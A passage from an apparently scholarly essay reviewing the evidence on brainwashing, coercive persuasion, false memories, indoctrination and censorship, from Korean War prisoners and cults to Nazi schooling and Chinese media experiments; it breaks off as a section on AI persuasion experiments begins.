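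Tom might supply the core himself. A footnote in *Brainstorms* credits Joan Straumanis with another possible outcome, in which Tom unconsciously makes up beliefs that reconcile the inserted one with his others. In Dennett's later video *How Does the Brain Store Beliefs?*, a patient asked for the brother's name says that it's Alfonso, and that he drives a taxi and lives in the suburbs with his wife and two children. This patient neither drops the belief nor contradicts himself. He misremembers, but he may reason quite well from what he now believes.

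Slow change is another difficulty, because Tom can test a new belief only against the beliefs he has at the time. Suppose an agent wants to convince him that his honest sister is a thief. He would reject the accusation today, but he might accept that she forgot to repay a small loan, a few months later that she is short of money, and then that she was evasive about their mother's savings. Each belief makes the next more plausible. After several years he believes the accusation, without ever having accepted a claim that clashed badly with his existing beliefs. Testing for coherence alone would not have protected him, though checking the bank statements might have.

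The argument also has little bearing on removing beliefs. An inserted belief in a brother needs other beliefs about his name and history, but if the surgeon erases Tom's memory of a cousin he met once, nothing has to replace it. Tom may never notice the gap unless he comes across a photograph.

Dennett's argument therefore rules out adding an isolated belief that contradicts much of what a person already thinks while leaving that person's reasoning intact. O'Brien demands roughly this when he tells Winston to look at four fingers and see five. The argument doesn't rule out adding a belief that fits the person's other beliefs, adding a contradictory belief along with others that support it, or bringing the person to the contradictory belief gradually.

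### Breaking a mind and steering it

In these cases the agent can break or steer a person's mind. Breaking it destroys the person's ability to form and test beliefs, while steering it leaves that ability intact but controls the resulting beliefs, usually by controlling the information available to the person. Winston suffers both. The pain and the stunning machine break him, at least for a while, whereas the forged newspapers had been steering his neighbours for years.

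Dennett makes a similar distinction when he asks whether Tom would be responsible for acting rashly on a surgically implanted belief. If the surgery has badly damaged his rationality, Tom is not responsible, for the same reason that an insane person isn't. If he can still reason, his responsibility depends on whether he took reasonable care to examine his beliefs before acting. Even a man who reasons perfectly well is excused if the network of falsehoods implanted in him is so extensive and well made that normal care wouldn't have exposed it.

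Rorty's account of cruelty fits breaking a mind much better than steering one. Suppose O'Brien had worked so gradually that Winston ended up with a coherent set of Party beliefs. Winston could then justify himself to himself, as O'Brien can, so he wouldn't have the kind of injury that Rorty considered the worst. Conant's account covers this case, because Winston's beliefs would no longer depend on what had happened. It also covers people whom nobody has hurt. During the Spanish Civil War, Orwell saw newspapers describe great battles where there had been no fighting, and saw British intellectuals build their opinions on the reports. Conant observes that these people still understood the concepts they used and formed definite beliefs. But those beliefs depended only on their party's agreed version of events.

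A ruler who breaks people's minds also loses much of their usefulness. Conant notes that the Party needs its members to think and judge without ever reaching a conclusion it dislikes, while believing that they are simply following the evidence. He argues that no consistent set of rules could meet all these demands, so members have to keep adjusting their memories and then forget doing so. Even in the novel, two and two must still make four for anyone designing a gun. Steering largely avoids this problem, because the ruler can leave people's reasoning intact and give them false information.

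Steering is weak in a different way, because a person whose mind still works can find evidence against an implanted belief. Dennett says that even a large network of implanted beliefs will last only if the beliefs win "evidential showdowns" with conflicting claims. The surgeon who made Tom believe he has a brother in Cleveland therefore has to worry that Tom will ask his mother, check his birth certificate or try to phone the brother. An agent with total power could forge the certificate, coach the mother and hire an actor to answer the phone, but an agent with that much control over the evidence wouldn't need the surgery.

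The two kinds of victim need different help. If an agent has only steered Tom, he can work out that he has no brother once someone gives him an accurate copy of the family records. If the agent has broken him, he may read the records, agree with every line, and still talk about his brother in Cleveland.

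## What coercion has done to prisoners' and converts' beliefs

Many Americans in the 1950s feared that Chinese communists had learned to do what O'Brien does to Winston. They called it "brainwashing", a word that the journalist Edward Hunter introduced into English in October 1950. It comes from the Chinese *hsi nao*, which, according to Schein, Schneier and Barker's *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), refers to clearing people's minds of what remains of the old society so that they can take their place in the new one.

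Hunter published his article before Chinese troops entered the Korean War, so he can't have been describing American prisoners of the Chinese. Newspapers applied the word "brainwashing" to them later, after some had signed confessions or broadcast for the enemy. The CIA's *Brainwashing from a Psychological Viewpoint* objects that people use the word for everything from mass education to interrogation, and that it hints at secret oriental knowledge of drugs and hypnosis. Schein's more exact term, "coercive persuasion", means trying to change belief through confinement, pressure and control of surroundings, whether or not the attempt works.

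### The prisoners in Korea

The Defense Advisory Committee on Prisoners of War's *POW* (1955) gives the main official count. The enemy captured 7,190 Americans, of whom 2,730 died in the camps and 4,428 came home. Military intelligence officers questioned the conduct of 565 of the returnees, then cleared 373 of them or dropped their cases. The other 192, about one in 23 returnees, remained under suspicion of serious offences. A further 21 men refused repatriation. The committee thought few of the 21 were sincere converts, since some faced accusations of informing on fellow prisoners and had good reason to stay away. Most of them left China over the next dozen years or so, though that doesn't prove they had given up its doctrine.

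Far more than 192 men cooperated in some way. Nearly all told interrogators more than the name, rank, number and date of birth that the Geneva Conventions required, and many signed or wrote something for their captors. Of 78 men under duress, 38 signed confessions that they had taken part in germ warfare. Most prisoners went through lectures, compulsory reading and debates, and those who seemed receptive might get better food and tobacco. But the committee called the percentage who sincerely converted "infinitesimal".

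That word is only an impression, because the committee counted offences and didn't measure beliefs. A man who informed on his friends for tobacco would be among the 192 even if he rejected Marxism, and a quiet convert who harmed nobody might be left out. The returning men were also talking to officers who could have them prosecuted, so any who were still communists had a motive to hide it. The committee wanted to reassure the public, and it reported only two years after the prisoners came home. Its figures are good evidence that mass conversion didn't happen, but they don't show how many men kept some of their new beliefs.

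Prisoners can also change sides without any special technique. According to the committee's history, about 3,170 Union prisoners joined the Southern forces during the American Civil War, and about 5,452 Confederate prisoners joined the Northern army.

### What the interrogators got

For *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions from Air Force Prisoners of War* (1957), Albert Biderman, a social scientist working for the US Air Force, studied long interviews with the 235 airmen whom the Chinese returned. Their captors had tried to extract false confessions from about half of them, and at least one other airman had died during such an attempt.

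The Chinese interrogators wanted much more than a signed confession. Their ideal prisoner would describe his invented crimes in detail, explain them as part of a political conspiracy, repent, and thank his captors for his new convictions. Biderman therefore distinguished between the interrogators' two jobs: making a man willing to comply and teaching him what compliance involved.

To make prisoners comply, interrogators used isolation, exhaustion, hunger and threats, all of which police had used for centuries. Beatings were particularly likely to fail. Making a man stand still for hours or days worked better, because the pain seemed to come from his own body and he used up his determination fighting himself. Teaching prisoners what to confess was harder, since interrogators rarely said what they wanted. Prisoners had to guess their crimes from hints, and some who appeared to be resisting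 simply hadn't worked out what to confess.

Biderman arranged prisoners' possible responses on a scale from refusing to talk to accepting their guilt as literally true and identifying with their captors. He reports that the behaviour at this last extreme "did not occur". Men who faced persistent pressure ended up in between. Some wrote a confession and then refused to sign it, some planted contradictions in it, and some bargained down to a lesser crime. Even the more compliant responses include pretended repentance. Biderman thought there was more resistance than compliance in almost every case.

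So the interrogators changed what many of these men professed, but there is little sign that they changed the men's beliefs. The ideology didn't help them get confessions either. North Korean interrogators, who simply demanded the statements they wanted, got them faster.

This result warrants caution. Few airmen got the full treatment, and Biderman says that the interrogators' success rate tripled as they gained experience, so a longer war might have produced worse results. Men who had confessed also had strong reason to tell the Air Force that they never meant it. But the men sabotaged many of the half-confessions as they wrote them, which is better evidence of what they thought than anything they said afterwards.

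### Longer imprisonment in China

Captors in mainland China often had years to try to change a prisoner's beliefs. In Hong Kong in 1954 and 1955, the American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton interviewed 40 people who had been through what the Chinese government called thought reform. Twenty-five were Westerners released from Chinese prisons, and 15 were Chinese who had fled after indoctrination, mostly in universities.

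Some of Lifton's subjects had gone further than Biderman's airmen. A French doctor who had spent more than three years in prison told Lifton that he came to believe his false confession in a peculiar way. He wasn't fully convinced, but he accepted it because disagreeing always brought more trouble. It is hard to say whether this was belief, and the doctor himself seems to have been unsure. Other prisoners arrived in Hong Kong still defending their captors. Lifton stayed in touch with many of the Westerners over the next few years and found that most moved back towards their earlier views and very few stayed converted, though some remained troubled by what had happened to them.

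Lifton's sample of 40 was small, and he described only 11 of them in detail, as the sociologist James Richardson notes in *A critique of brainwashing claims*. A bigger problem is that all of the Chinese subjects had fled China. Anyone whom thought reform had permanently convinced would probably have stayed there, where Lifton couldn't interview them. We can therefore learn little from his interviews about how often thought reform worked on people who stayed under the government that ran it.

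Schein's account of coercive persuasion helps to explain why this matters. He described three stages, taken from the psychologist Kurt Lewin:

1. In *unfreezing*, captors make a prisoner's existing beliefs and self-image hard to maintain. They cut him off from everyone who shares them, and they treat him as guilty until he begins to doubt himself.
2. In *changing*, he looks for a way out of this state and finds it in the views of the people around him, often cellmates who are further along than he is.
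3. In *refreezing*, the new views settle in because they fit with the rest of what he thinks and because other people keep confirming them.

On this account, a prisoner who goes home after the second stage should tend to lose his new beliefs, because nobody there confirms them. This matches what Lifton saw. It also fits Dennett's point about the brother in Cleveland, that a belief needs support from many other beliefs, and adds that some of the support comes from other people. But Richardson says that Schein's original work rested on 15 American civilians who had come back from Chinese prisons. All of them had left the surroundings that the third stage requires. The stages describe reasonably well how conversions happen and fade, but 15 cases are too few to show how often a prisoner gets through all three.

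### MKUltra and Montreal

The CIA wanted to know whether drugs and other technology could do better. Its MKUltra programme, which began in 1953, looked for ways to make people talk, wipe their memories and control what they did. Researchers gave people LSD, sometimes without telling them, and tried hypnosis and electroshock. John Marks, who wrote a history of the programme in 1979 from surviving documents, concluded that by 1963 the agency had found no reliable way to brainwash anyone. Its attempts tended to end in amnesia or catatonia. The CIA destroyed most of the files in 1973, so nobody can check every experiment, but it would have had good reason to continue the programme if it had found a dependable method.

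The psychiatrist Ewen Cameron, whose work in Montreal the CIA partly funded from 1957, tried to cure mental illness by erasing patients' unhealthy patterns of thought and replacing them. He used repeated electroshock and weeks of drug-induced sleep to erase the old patterns, then played recorded messages over and over to instill new ones. The erasing did terrible harm. Patients lost memories, sometimes covering years, and some never recovered them. There is no good evidence that the recordings gave anyone a lasting set of new beliefs. Cameron's patients were already ill and he ran no proper controls, so his results can't show exactly how much each technique contributed. They do show that damaging a mind is very different from controlling what it believes. A patient who has lost much of his past has also lost many of the beliefs that a new belief would have to fit.

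### Workshops with unlocked doors

In the 1970s people extended the idea of brainwashing from prisons to new religious movements, which usually held nobody by force. The idea became much more popular after November 1978, when more than 900 followers of the preacher Jim Jones died at Jonestown, his settlement in Guyana, most of them from cyanide. Mind control seemed to explain why people would die on one man's orders. Eileen Barker (1986), in *Religious Movements*, a review of the research, points out that it isn't clear everyone died willingly. Nearly 300 of the dead were children under 17, and several people had been shot while trying to escape.

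Barker, a British sociologist, had by then studied the Unification Church. Outsiders called its members Moonies, after its founder, Sun Myung Moon. Parents were hearing that the church's techniques were irresistible, and some paid "deprogrammers" to kidnap their adult children and confine them until they renounced it. *Stepping out of the ivory tower* (2011) describes how Barker followed more than a thousand people who attended residential workshops in the London area in 1979. About 90% didn't join, and most of those who joined left of their own accord within two years. The Spectator's review of her book on the study (1984) reported that 10% joined for more than a week and 4% were still full-time members two years later.

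An American study found much the same. In *Psychological induction into the large-group*, Marc Galanter (1980) gave questionnaires to people taking a 21-day series of Unification workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and 9% eventually joined. The joiners accepted the church's beliefs no more strongly than people who dropped out late, but they had weaker ties to people outside the church. This suggests that friends and family influenced who joined more than doctrine did.

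These numbers show that the workshops were not irresistible, but they may still have had an effect. Critics of the church have replied that 4% is a lot of people to give up their jobs for a movement after a short workshop, and that the American evangelist Billy Graham got only about 1% of his audiences to come forward, after which they went home to their ordinary lives. The comparison is loose, since people who agree to attend a residential workshop are probably more interested than people who go to hear a famous preacher. Because the attenders were probably already interested, we also can't use Barker's percentages to predict how the techniques would work on the general public. Neither study randomly assigned people to attend or stay away, so we don't know how many of the joiners would have found the church, or something like it, anyway.

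Barker also reports that most of the first cohort of children born into the church have since left, though they were exposed to it for far longer than anyone at a workshop. But unlike the weaver's daughter, they lived in societies where almost everybody outside the movement believed something else.

### Singer, her critics and the psychologists' association

The American psychologist Margaret Singer, who had studied prisoners returned from the Korean War, argued that cults can control recruits without confining them, by manipulating their affection, guilt and dependence. She thought this psychological coercion may work better than physical coercion. She testified in court for former members, and juries awarded some of them millions of dollars.

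Richardson and the forensic psychologist Dick Anthony, who were among Singer's main opponents, accused her and her allies of claiming much more than Lifton and Schein had found. Anthony and his colleague Thomas Robbins called the older view "soft determinism", in which pressure influences people who still have their own motives and can resist. They called the newer view "hard determinism", in which the right technique turns people into robots. Richardson added that many recruits were looking for a new life before they met these groups, which were bad at keeping them. For example, more than 57,000 people had joined the Children of God over 25 years, but only about 3,000 adult members remained.

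The critics also questioned Singer's evidence. According to Barker's review, supporters of the brainwashing theory had rarely studied current members and relied mainly on people who had left, especially after deprogramming. People who left on their own were considerably less hostile. Richardson argues that deprogrammers taught their captives the theory of brainwashing, and that accepting it was part of what counted as a successful deprogramming.

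This objection to the testimony is fair, but it creates a problem for the critics. If deprogrammers could lock someone in a room and change how he understood his own past, then coercive persuasion sometimes works. Singer's side had the opposite problem, since a supposedly irreversible technique shouldn't give way to a few days of argument. Barker observed that deprogramming often failed too, and that people went back to the movement more fanatical than before.

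The sociologists had selection problems too. They needed the movements' permission to study current members, and members who are being watched by a leader may say what the leader wants to hear. Colleagues also criticised some scholars for attending conferences that the Unification Church had paid for. Barker got independent funding and a membership list from which to choose interviewees at random, which addresses some of these concerns. *Cult Awareness Groups and NRM Scholars* (Langone, 2005) describes two camps, "sympathizers" and "critics", who only later began to talk productively with each other.

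In 1983 the American Psychological Association asked Singer to chair a task force on deceptive and indirect persuasion. The task force concluded that such techniques had seriously harmed thousands of people. In May 1987 the association's board for social and ethical responsibility rejected the task force's report for lacking scientific rigour and even-handedness, but said it didn't have enough information to take a position of its own. The board therefore did not find that brainwashing doesn't exist, though people often cite its decision as if it had. Earlier that year the association had signed a court brief against the theory of coercive persuasion and then withdrawn its name. In 1990 a federal court excluded Singer's testimony from a fraud trial because scientists did not generally accept her theory, and other American courts followed.

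The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki thought his colleagues had rejected a useful idea along with its exaggerated version. In papers published in 1997 and 1998, he argued that brainwashing explains how some groups keep members, and that looking for it in recruitment was a mistake. On his account, an intense process inside the group makes a committed member feel that leaving would mean losing his whole identity. Barker's workshop figures don't count against this, because most of the workshop participants never became committed members.

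Zablocki's version is much more plausible than Singer's, but harder to test. Someone who has spent ten years in a commune may also stay because his spouse, friends and job are there. Part of Zablocki's evidence was that a large number of former members described such a process in interviews, but many of them could have learned the description after leaving. A better test would follow members of one group who had similar ties but went through different amounts of the treatment, and see who left.

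### Beliefs planted by a relative's word

Psychologists have had more success with a much smaller aim: making people believe that something happened to them in childhood that never did. *Current state of 'lost in the mall'* (Drouin, Ross and Cornelius, 2025) reviews these experiments. In the original, published by Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell in 1995, relatives of 24 participants supplied three true stories from each participant's childhood, and the researchers added a false one about getting lost in a shopping centre at about five. After reading the stories in a booklet and being interviewed twice, about 25% of participants seemed to remember the false event fully or in part.

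Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated the study in 2023 with 123 people, and their coders counted 35% as having a false memory, though only 8% had a full one. When asked directly, only 14% of participants said they remembered the event. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin reviewed the transcripts and found that about half of the apparent false memories might describe real occasions, such as getting lost somewhere else. They suggested that the true rate could be as low as 4%. Murphy and Loftus, each writing with colleagues, replied that real memories also contain mistakes and borrowed details, and that some of the details Andrews and Brewin looked for were arbitrary.

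In a better-known study, Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter reported that 70% of participants in one condition came to remember committing a crime as teenagers. Kimberley Wade and colleagues recoded the interviews under stricter definitions and got 26% to 30%, because many participants had only accepted or imagined the event. *False memories in forensic psychology* describes a pooled analysis of 423 reports from several studies, which found full false memories in 22% and partial ones in 8.5%. *Misrepresentations and Flawed Logic About the Prevalence of False Memories* (Nash, Wade and colleagues, 2016) argues against treating any such figure as an upper limit, since the interviews were few and gentle.

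The 2023 study's most important finding about belief is that a further 52% of participants believed they had been lost in the shopping centre even though they couldn't remember it. Some of them may have been right, if they had once got lost without the relative knowing. The researchers planted a specific false belief in the rest without force and with very little effort.

But it is reasonable to believe what your mother seems to have said about your childhood. The researchers supplied false evidence, and the participants used their own judgement to draw a conclusion from it. The belief also fitted their lives and accepting it did them no harm, so we can infer little from the study about whether anyone could plant a belief that someone had strong reasons to reject. Most participants gave the belief up once the researchers explained the deception, although three still insisted that they had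 been lost.

### Four outcomes

People who argue about whether brainwashing works often have different results in mind. Compliance is a change in what someone says or does, without a change in belief. In a temporary conversion, the person sincerely holds the new belief but loses it after leaving the surroundings that supported it. A lasting conversion survives after the person has left those surroundings and can hear opposing views. Damage is an injury to memory, reasoning or emotional health, whatever the person ends up believing.

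| Outcome | Best evidence | How common | What could distort it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Biderman's airmen | Very common under pressure | Men who had confessed had reason to deny believing it |
| Temporary conversion | Some of Lifton's Westerners; Unification members who left | Unclear in prisons; a small minority of workshop attenders | Fear or loyalty can look like belief |
| Lasting conversion | The few who stayed converted or stayed in the church | Rare in these samples | Lifton couldn't interview converts who stayed in China; some church members may have joined without pressure |
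| Damage | Cameron's patients | Frequent under his treatment | Patients were already ill, and there was no proper control group |

It can be very hard to tell which outcome has occurred. The Symbionese Liberation Army, a small militant group, kidnapped the newspaper heiress Patty Hearst in 1974, when she was 19. Within weeks she announced that she was joining it, and she later helped it rob a bank. When police arrested her in 1975, she gave her occupation as "urban guerrilla", but she disowned the group before her trial. Her lawyers compared her to the prisoners in Korea and said she had acted under coercion, but the jury convicted her.

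Hearst's behaviour fits compliance if she was afraid the whole time, and temporary conversion if she meant what she said to the police. Such a conversion would refute factual inviolability if her captors had overridden her judgement, but not if they had controlled what she heard until joining them seemed reasonable to her.

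## Schools, censorship and propaganda

Patty Hearst's captors controlled what she heard for a few weeks. A government that runs the schools and blocks foreign news can do much the same to a whole population for decades. The evidence on how well this works looks contradictory at first. American political campaigns spend heavily to change voters' minds and mostly fail, but Germans who grew up under the Nazis were still unusually anti-Semitic half a century after the regime fell.

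### Campaigns that move almost nobody

Some of the best evidence that people resist mass persuasion comes from American elections. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field studies and added nine of their own, testing how real campaigns affected the voters they chose to target. From the earlier studies, their best guess is that a letter, call, visit or advertisement in the last two months of a general election changes the vote of about one person in 800. They think those studies allow an estimate of one in 175 at most. The average effect in their own nine studies was also roughly zero.

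The voters in the new studies did receive the message. In most of the studies, canvassers talked to people on their doorsteps, giving a randomly chosen group a political message and the rest a message about something else. The campaign group measured opinions in separate surveys on many topics, so that voters wouldn't connect the questions with the visit. The canvassers were also competent, since the same group raised support for its candidate in a Philadelphia primary by about 11 percentage points.

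Timing made a large difference. In late August 2016, canvassing in Ohio raised support for the Democratic Senate candidate by about 6 points, but the effect had disappeared by election day, and the same canvassing in the autumn had no immediate effect. Television advertisements for the Texas governor Rick Perry, shown many months before an election, moved voters by about 5 points for less than a week. Kalla and Broockman think that early messages work because voters have heard little else, and that most people later make up their minds based on news coverage, rival arguments and party labels. In American votes on ballot measures, which carry no party label, campaign contact had an average effect of about 3 points. Nearly all of those contests were competitive, so opposition alone isn't enough to cancel a campaign's effect.

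### How people check what they hear

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the French cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that we should expect mass persuasion to fail most of the time. Speakers often gain by misleading listeners. If listeners believed whatever they heard, speakers would exploit them until listening no longer benefited them. Since people still listen to one another, they must have ways of telling good information from bad. Mercier calls these ways "open vigilance" because they allow people to accept useful messages as well as reject harmful ones.

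Suppose a colleague tells Ana that the bridge on her way home is closed. On Mercier's account, she first compares the claim with what she already believes. She drove over the bridge this morning, so the claim doesn't fit, and by default she keeps her old belief or changes it only slightly. A good argument can overcome this. If her colleague adds that the river has risen two metres since noon, she can see for herself why the bridge might be closed.

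Without an argument, Ana has to judge the source. She may ask whether her colleague has just come from the river, whether he is usually right about such things, and whether he gains if she believes him, perhaps because he wants her to stay and finish a report. The same claim from two other people counts for more if they found out separately than if they are repeating him.

A campaign leaflet does badly on nearly all of these checks when it reaches a loyal supporter of the other party. It contradicts what she believes, its arguments are usually thin, and its sender obviously wants her vote. Mercier thinks that people who are too tired or distracted to consider a message carefully use only the crudest check and reject whatever doesn't fit what they already believe. This contradicts the popular idea that such people will believe anything.

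But all these checks rely on information that somebody else may control. Ana compares new claims with her existing beliefs, but a child starts with very few beliefs about history or economics. She also counts independent sources, and a censor can remove the ones that disagree. She trusts people who have been right before, and most of what a teacher tells a seven-year-old is right. A child's vigilance could therefore work well and still lead her to believe what the education ministry wants her to believe.

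### Two generations of schoolchildren

The Nazi government rewrote the whole school curriculum around race and made young people join the Hitler Youth, where the lessons continued. Voigtländer and Voth (2015), in *Nazi indoctrination and anti-Semitic beliefs in Germany*, looked for lasting effects in surveys from 1996 and 2006 of 5,300 people in 264 towns and cities. Respondents counted as committed anti-Semites if they gave one of the two most hostile answers, on a seven-point scale, to each of three questions, such as whether Jews have too much influence in the world. Among people born outside the 1930s, 3.6% met this definition. People born in the 1930s were 5.8 percentage points more likely to meet it, after allowing for education and other differences.

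About nine in ten people born in the 1930s were still not classed as committed anti-Semites. The real share of committed anti-Semites may have been higher, because the surveys recorded what people professed and open anti-Semitism was disreputable in Germany by 1996. People born in the 1920s also had more hostile views on average, although the men were no more likely to be committed anti-Semites. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that many of the most fanatical young men had died in the Waffen-SS.

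Children of the 1930s also lived through bombing, defeat and occupation, so comparing generations can't show by itself that schools caused the difference. But the increase was larger in places where anti-Semitic parties had done well between 1890 and 1912, and it is hard to see why bombing would produce that pattern. The estimates imply that where those parties' vote share had been 10 percentage points higher, there were about four more committed anti-Semites per hundred people born in the 1930s, but less than one more per hundred in other generations.

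Local differences in the number of radios, cinema seats and Nazi party members had no detectable effect. Voigtländer and Voth infer that schools and youth organisations probably mattered most. This is plausible, but every German town had Nazi schools, so there were no towns without them for comparison.

A Jerusalem Post article co-written by Sokol (2015) quotes Voth as saying that the way indoctrination works "has to be compatible to something people already believe". But his own estimates suggest only that local prejudice made indoctrination more effective, not that indoctrination needed it. Even in places where the early anti-Semitic parties had won no votes, people born in the 1930s were about 4 points more likely to be committed anti-Semites, though some of these places may have been prejudiced anyway, since the parties didn't field candidates everywhere.

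Between 2004 and 2010, the Chinese government introduced new senior high school textbooks that it openly intended to shape students' political views. One textbook writer, quoted in VoxEU's *curriculum and ideology*, called writing the politics textbook "an act at the state level". Provinces adopted the books in different years, so students of the same age had studied different curricula depending on where they lived. This allowed a cleaner comparison, which *Curriculum and ideology* (Cantoni, Chen and colleagues, 2017) used to separate the effect of the textbooks from other changes over time and differences between provinces.

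Cantoni and colleagues surveyed about 2,000 students at Peking University. Those who had studied the new curriculum at school trusted government officials more, held different views about democracy in China, and were more sceptical of free markets. Evidence on whether they also behaved differently was mixed. Peking University admits some of the country's best exam candidates, who may have learned the textbooks unusually thoroughly, so the effect on an average student could be smaller. The students may also have been repeating answers that had earned them marks at school, though their remembering those answers would still be of some use to the government that wrote the textbooks.

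### Students who ignored the open internet

Chen and Yang (2018), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, ran the reverse experiment by giving people access to information their government was hiding. They randomly selected some of 1,800 university students in Beijing to receive 18 months of free access to tools that bypass China's internet censorship, while the rest carried on as usual. Nearly half of the students who were offered the tools never used them, and almost none of those who used them spent time on blocked foreign news sites.

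Some of the students also received small incentives to visit Western news sites for four months. They kept reading after the incentives stopped, spending on average 435% more time on foreign news sites. When the experiment ended, about 23% of the students who were new to these sites paid to keep their access. Chen and Yang conclude that students had mostly underestimated what they would find, and that fear of punishment had probably not kept them away. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." Felix Simon, who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, makes a related point about chatbots in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026), arguing that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them.

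The students who read foreign news learned more about censored events, trusted their government less, and were more likely to plan on studying abroad. They also became more pessimistic about China's economy. The researchers gave them a financial reason to state their real forecasts, so this is better evidence of a change in belief than an ordinary survey answer. Access and incentives together moved the median student from the 47th to the 55th percentile in a ranking of all the students by knowledge and attitudes. This moderate change was larger among students who had few other sources of uncensored news.

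This result fits poorly with Mercier's argument. The students already knew to some extent that their news was censored and slanted, so if they were vigilant, they should have discounted it. Chen and Yang found that they didn't discount it enough. Readers have difficulty correcting for an omission because they may know that something is missing without knowing what it is.

### A boycotted newspaper and a month of CNN

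Media owners in democracies have less control than the Chinese government, but they may still influence people who rely on one outlet. In 1989 a crush at the Hillsborough football stadium killed 97 Liverpool supporters, and the Sun, Britain's best-selling newspaper, falsely blamed the fans. People across Merseyside, the area around Liverpool, stopped buying it, and many never went back. The Sun was strongly hostile to European integration. Florian Foos and Daniel Bischof, in *Tabloid Media Campaigns and Public Opinion* (2022), used three decades of surveys to compare how attitudes to the European Union changed in Merseyside and elsewhere, and found that the boycott made attitudes in Merseyside more favourable.

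The boycott is a good natural experiment because people gave up the paper for reasons that had nothing to do with Europe. Large European grants to Merseyside from the 1990s onwards could also have made the EU more popular there. But grants alone wouldn't easily explain why Foos and Bischof found the change mainly among working-class people who had stopped reading the Sun and people who grew up during the boycott.

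Broockman and Kalla tested a shorter change in news sources in *Consuming Cross-Cutting Media Causes Learning and Moderates Attitudes* (2025). In September 2020 they recruited 763 regular viewers of Fox News, a conservative American channel, and offered a random 40% of them $15 an hour to watch its more liberal rival CNN for up to seven hours a week. These viewers learned about topics Fox had covered less, particularly the pandemic, and some of their political attitudes changed. They also became more doubtful that Fox would report bad news about Donald Trump. Two months later most of the effects had disappeared, and the viewers had largely gone back to Fox.

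Even committed partisans changed some of their views when they watched the other side's news for several hours a week. But the changes lasted only if they kept watching, and the viewers stopped watching CNN once the payments ended.

### Why schools succeed where campaigns fail

Age explains part of the contrast. Germans born before 1920 lived through the same dictatorship, mostly as adults, but did not become as anti-Semitic as people who were children at the time. The Merseyside boycott also had more effect on people who grew up with it. But the Beijing students and the Fox viewers were adults, and they changed their views within weeks or months. Age may affect how long a new belief lasts more than whether someone can acquire it.

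Repetition seems to matter less than people often suppose. American voters hear the same slogans for months with little effect, and German towns with more radios did not produce more young anti-Semites. This conclusion is uncertain because none of these studies varied only how often people heard a message, and because schools repeat their lessons for years.

Prior belief clearly matters, as shown by the German results and a 2008 campaign in Oregon that Kalla and Broockman describe. An abortion-rights group wrote only to voters who shared its views, many of whom wrongly thought their senator did too. The letters moved their votes by about 4 points by giving them a fact that mattered to them, without changing their values. Chinese textbooks had a similar advantage if students had few settled opinions about economic policy for the books to contradict.

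Trust probably matters as well, but these studies can't isolate its effect. The Beijing students came to trust foreign outlets more after reading them, which suggests that trust can result from exposure as well as lead to it. Merseyside readers lost trust in the Sun because of what it printed about people they knew, and they then stopped seeing its coverage of the EU.

The absence of rival sources explains the most. It fits the early campaign messages whose effects faded once others arrived, the larger effects on Beijing students with few other sources, and the Fox viewers who changed back. But the ballot measures show that competing messages don't protect people much unless they can tell whom to believe. Party labels help voters decide that, rightly or wrongly. A monopoly may also matter more for creating a belief than for maintaining it, since the Germans born in the 1930s spent most of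 their lives after the Nazi monopoly had ended, in a country where public life condemned anti-Semitism, yet the difference between them and other generations remained in 1996.

### Did propaganda change beliefs?

Mercier, by contrast, argues that Nazi propaganda worked mainly on people who were already anti-Semitic, and that it failed to make Germans accept things they strongly disliked, such as the killing of disabled people. On his account, many people repeated the regime's slogans to protect themselves or their careers. If so, propaganda changed what they said more than what they believed.

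This explains well how adults behaved in 1938, when saying the wrong thing could be dangerous. It can't explain the surveys of 1996 and 2006, when the regime was long gone and people had an interest in hiding anti-Semitism. Anti-Semitism also increased in places with no record of voting for anti-Semitic parties, which counts against the claim that propaganda only influenced people who already agreed with it.

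A better reply for Mercier is that the children judged their lessons sensibly given the little information they had. They trusted teachers who were usually right, and they met nobody who disagreed. This reply saves his account of how people evaluate messages but makes it much less reassuring, because people's judgement then protects them only as well as their surroundings allow. It also means that these studies don't refute factual inviolability, since the children may have used their own judgement throughout.

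People who think propaganda is powerful can also object that most of the campaign experiments measured the effect of one extra contact on people who were already living through an election, so they can't detect slow change. Kalla and Broockman acknowledge this. If each contact changed the vote of one person in 800 and the effects added up, twenty contacts would change one vote in 40. That is enough to decide a close election, though an ordinary experiment on a single contact would detect no effect. They also mention that American support for gay rights grew gradually, through sustained advocacy and the replacement of older generations by younger ones.

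But the objection assumes that small effects accumulate, and when researchers checked again later, the effects of campaign contact had usually faded. Small effects add up only if they build faster than they fade, which seems much more likely for a newspaper that someone reads every morning than for a leaflet. Researchers can randomly assign leaflets but not national school systems, so the evidence is best for the weakest influences. Evidence on the strongest ones has to come from comparing generations and regions that also differ in other ways.

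### What this means for Proast

The Beijing experiment comes close to testing Proast's claim that outside pressure can change beliefs indirectly. Making foreign news freely available had almost no effect, much as Proast expected of gentle admonition. A modest incentive got students to read it, and many of them changed their minds and chose to keep reading. Influencing what people choose to do can therefore change what at least some of them believe.

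This doesn't show that Proast's penalties would have worked. The researchers rewarded students for looking at the news, whatever they concluded from it, while Proast's fines would have punished people for dissenting. Locke's complaint that such fines bias people's judgement therefore still applies to Proast's proposal, though not to the students' rewards. The researchers also gave students a second side of the story, whereas an established church that fines dissenters is promoting the side people already hear from the pulpit.

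A ruler who wants to change beliefs would do better to control books and teachers, as Waldron suggests. The Beijing students show that this can work even when the controls are easy to get around. Chen and Yang calculate that China's censorship could survive even if many more students had free access to the open internet, because so few would use it to read the news, and those who did would tell too few others. When a student who regularly read foreign news knew about a censored event, her roommate was only 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it too.

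## How far AI systems change minds in experiments

Experiments on AI persuasion are larger and better controlled than most research on older kinds of propaganda, even though AI persuasion is new. Researchers can randomly assign adults to a conversation with an AI system, which they can't do with children and school systems. They can also keep the whole transcript and change one feature of the system at a time. The experiments' main weakness is that nearly all of them test a single short conversation with a paid participant.

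### Early results

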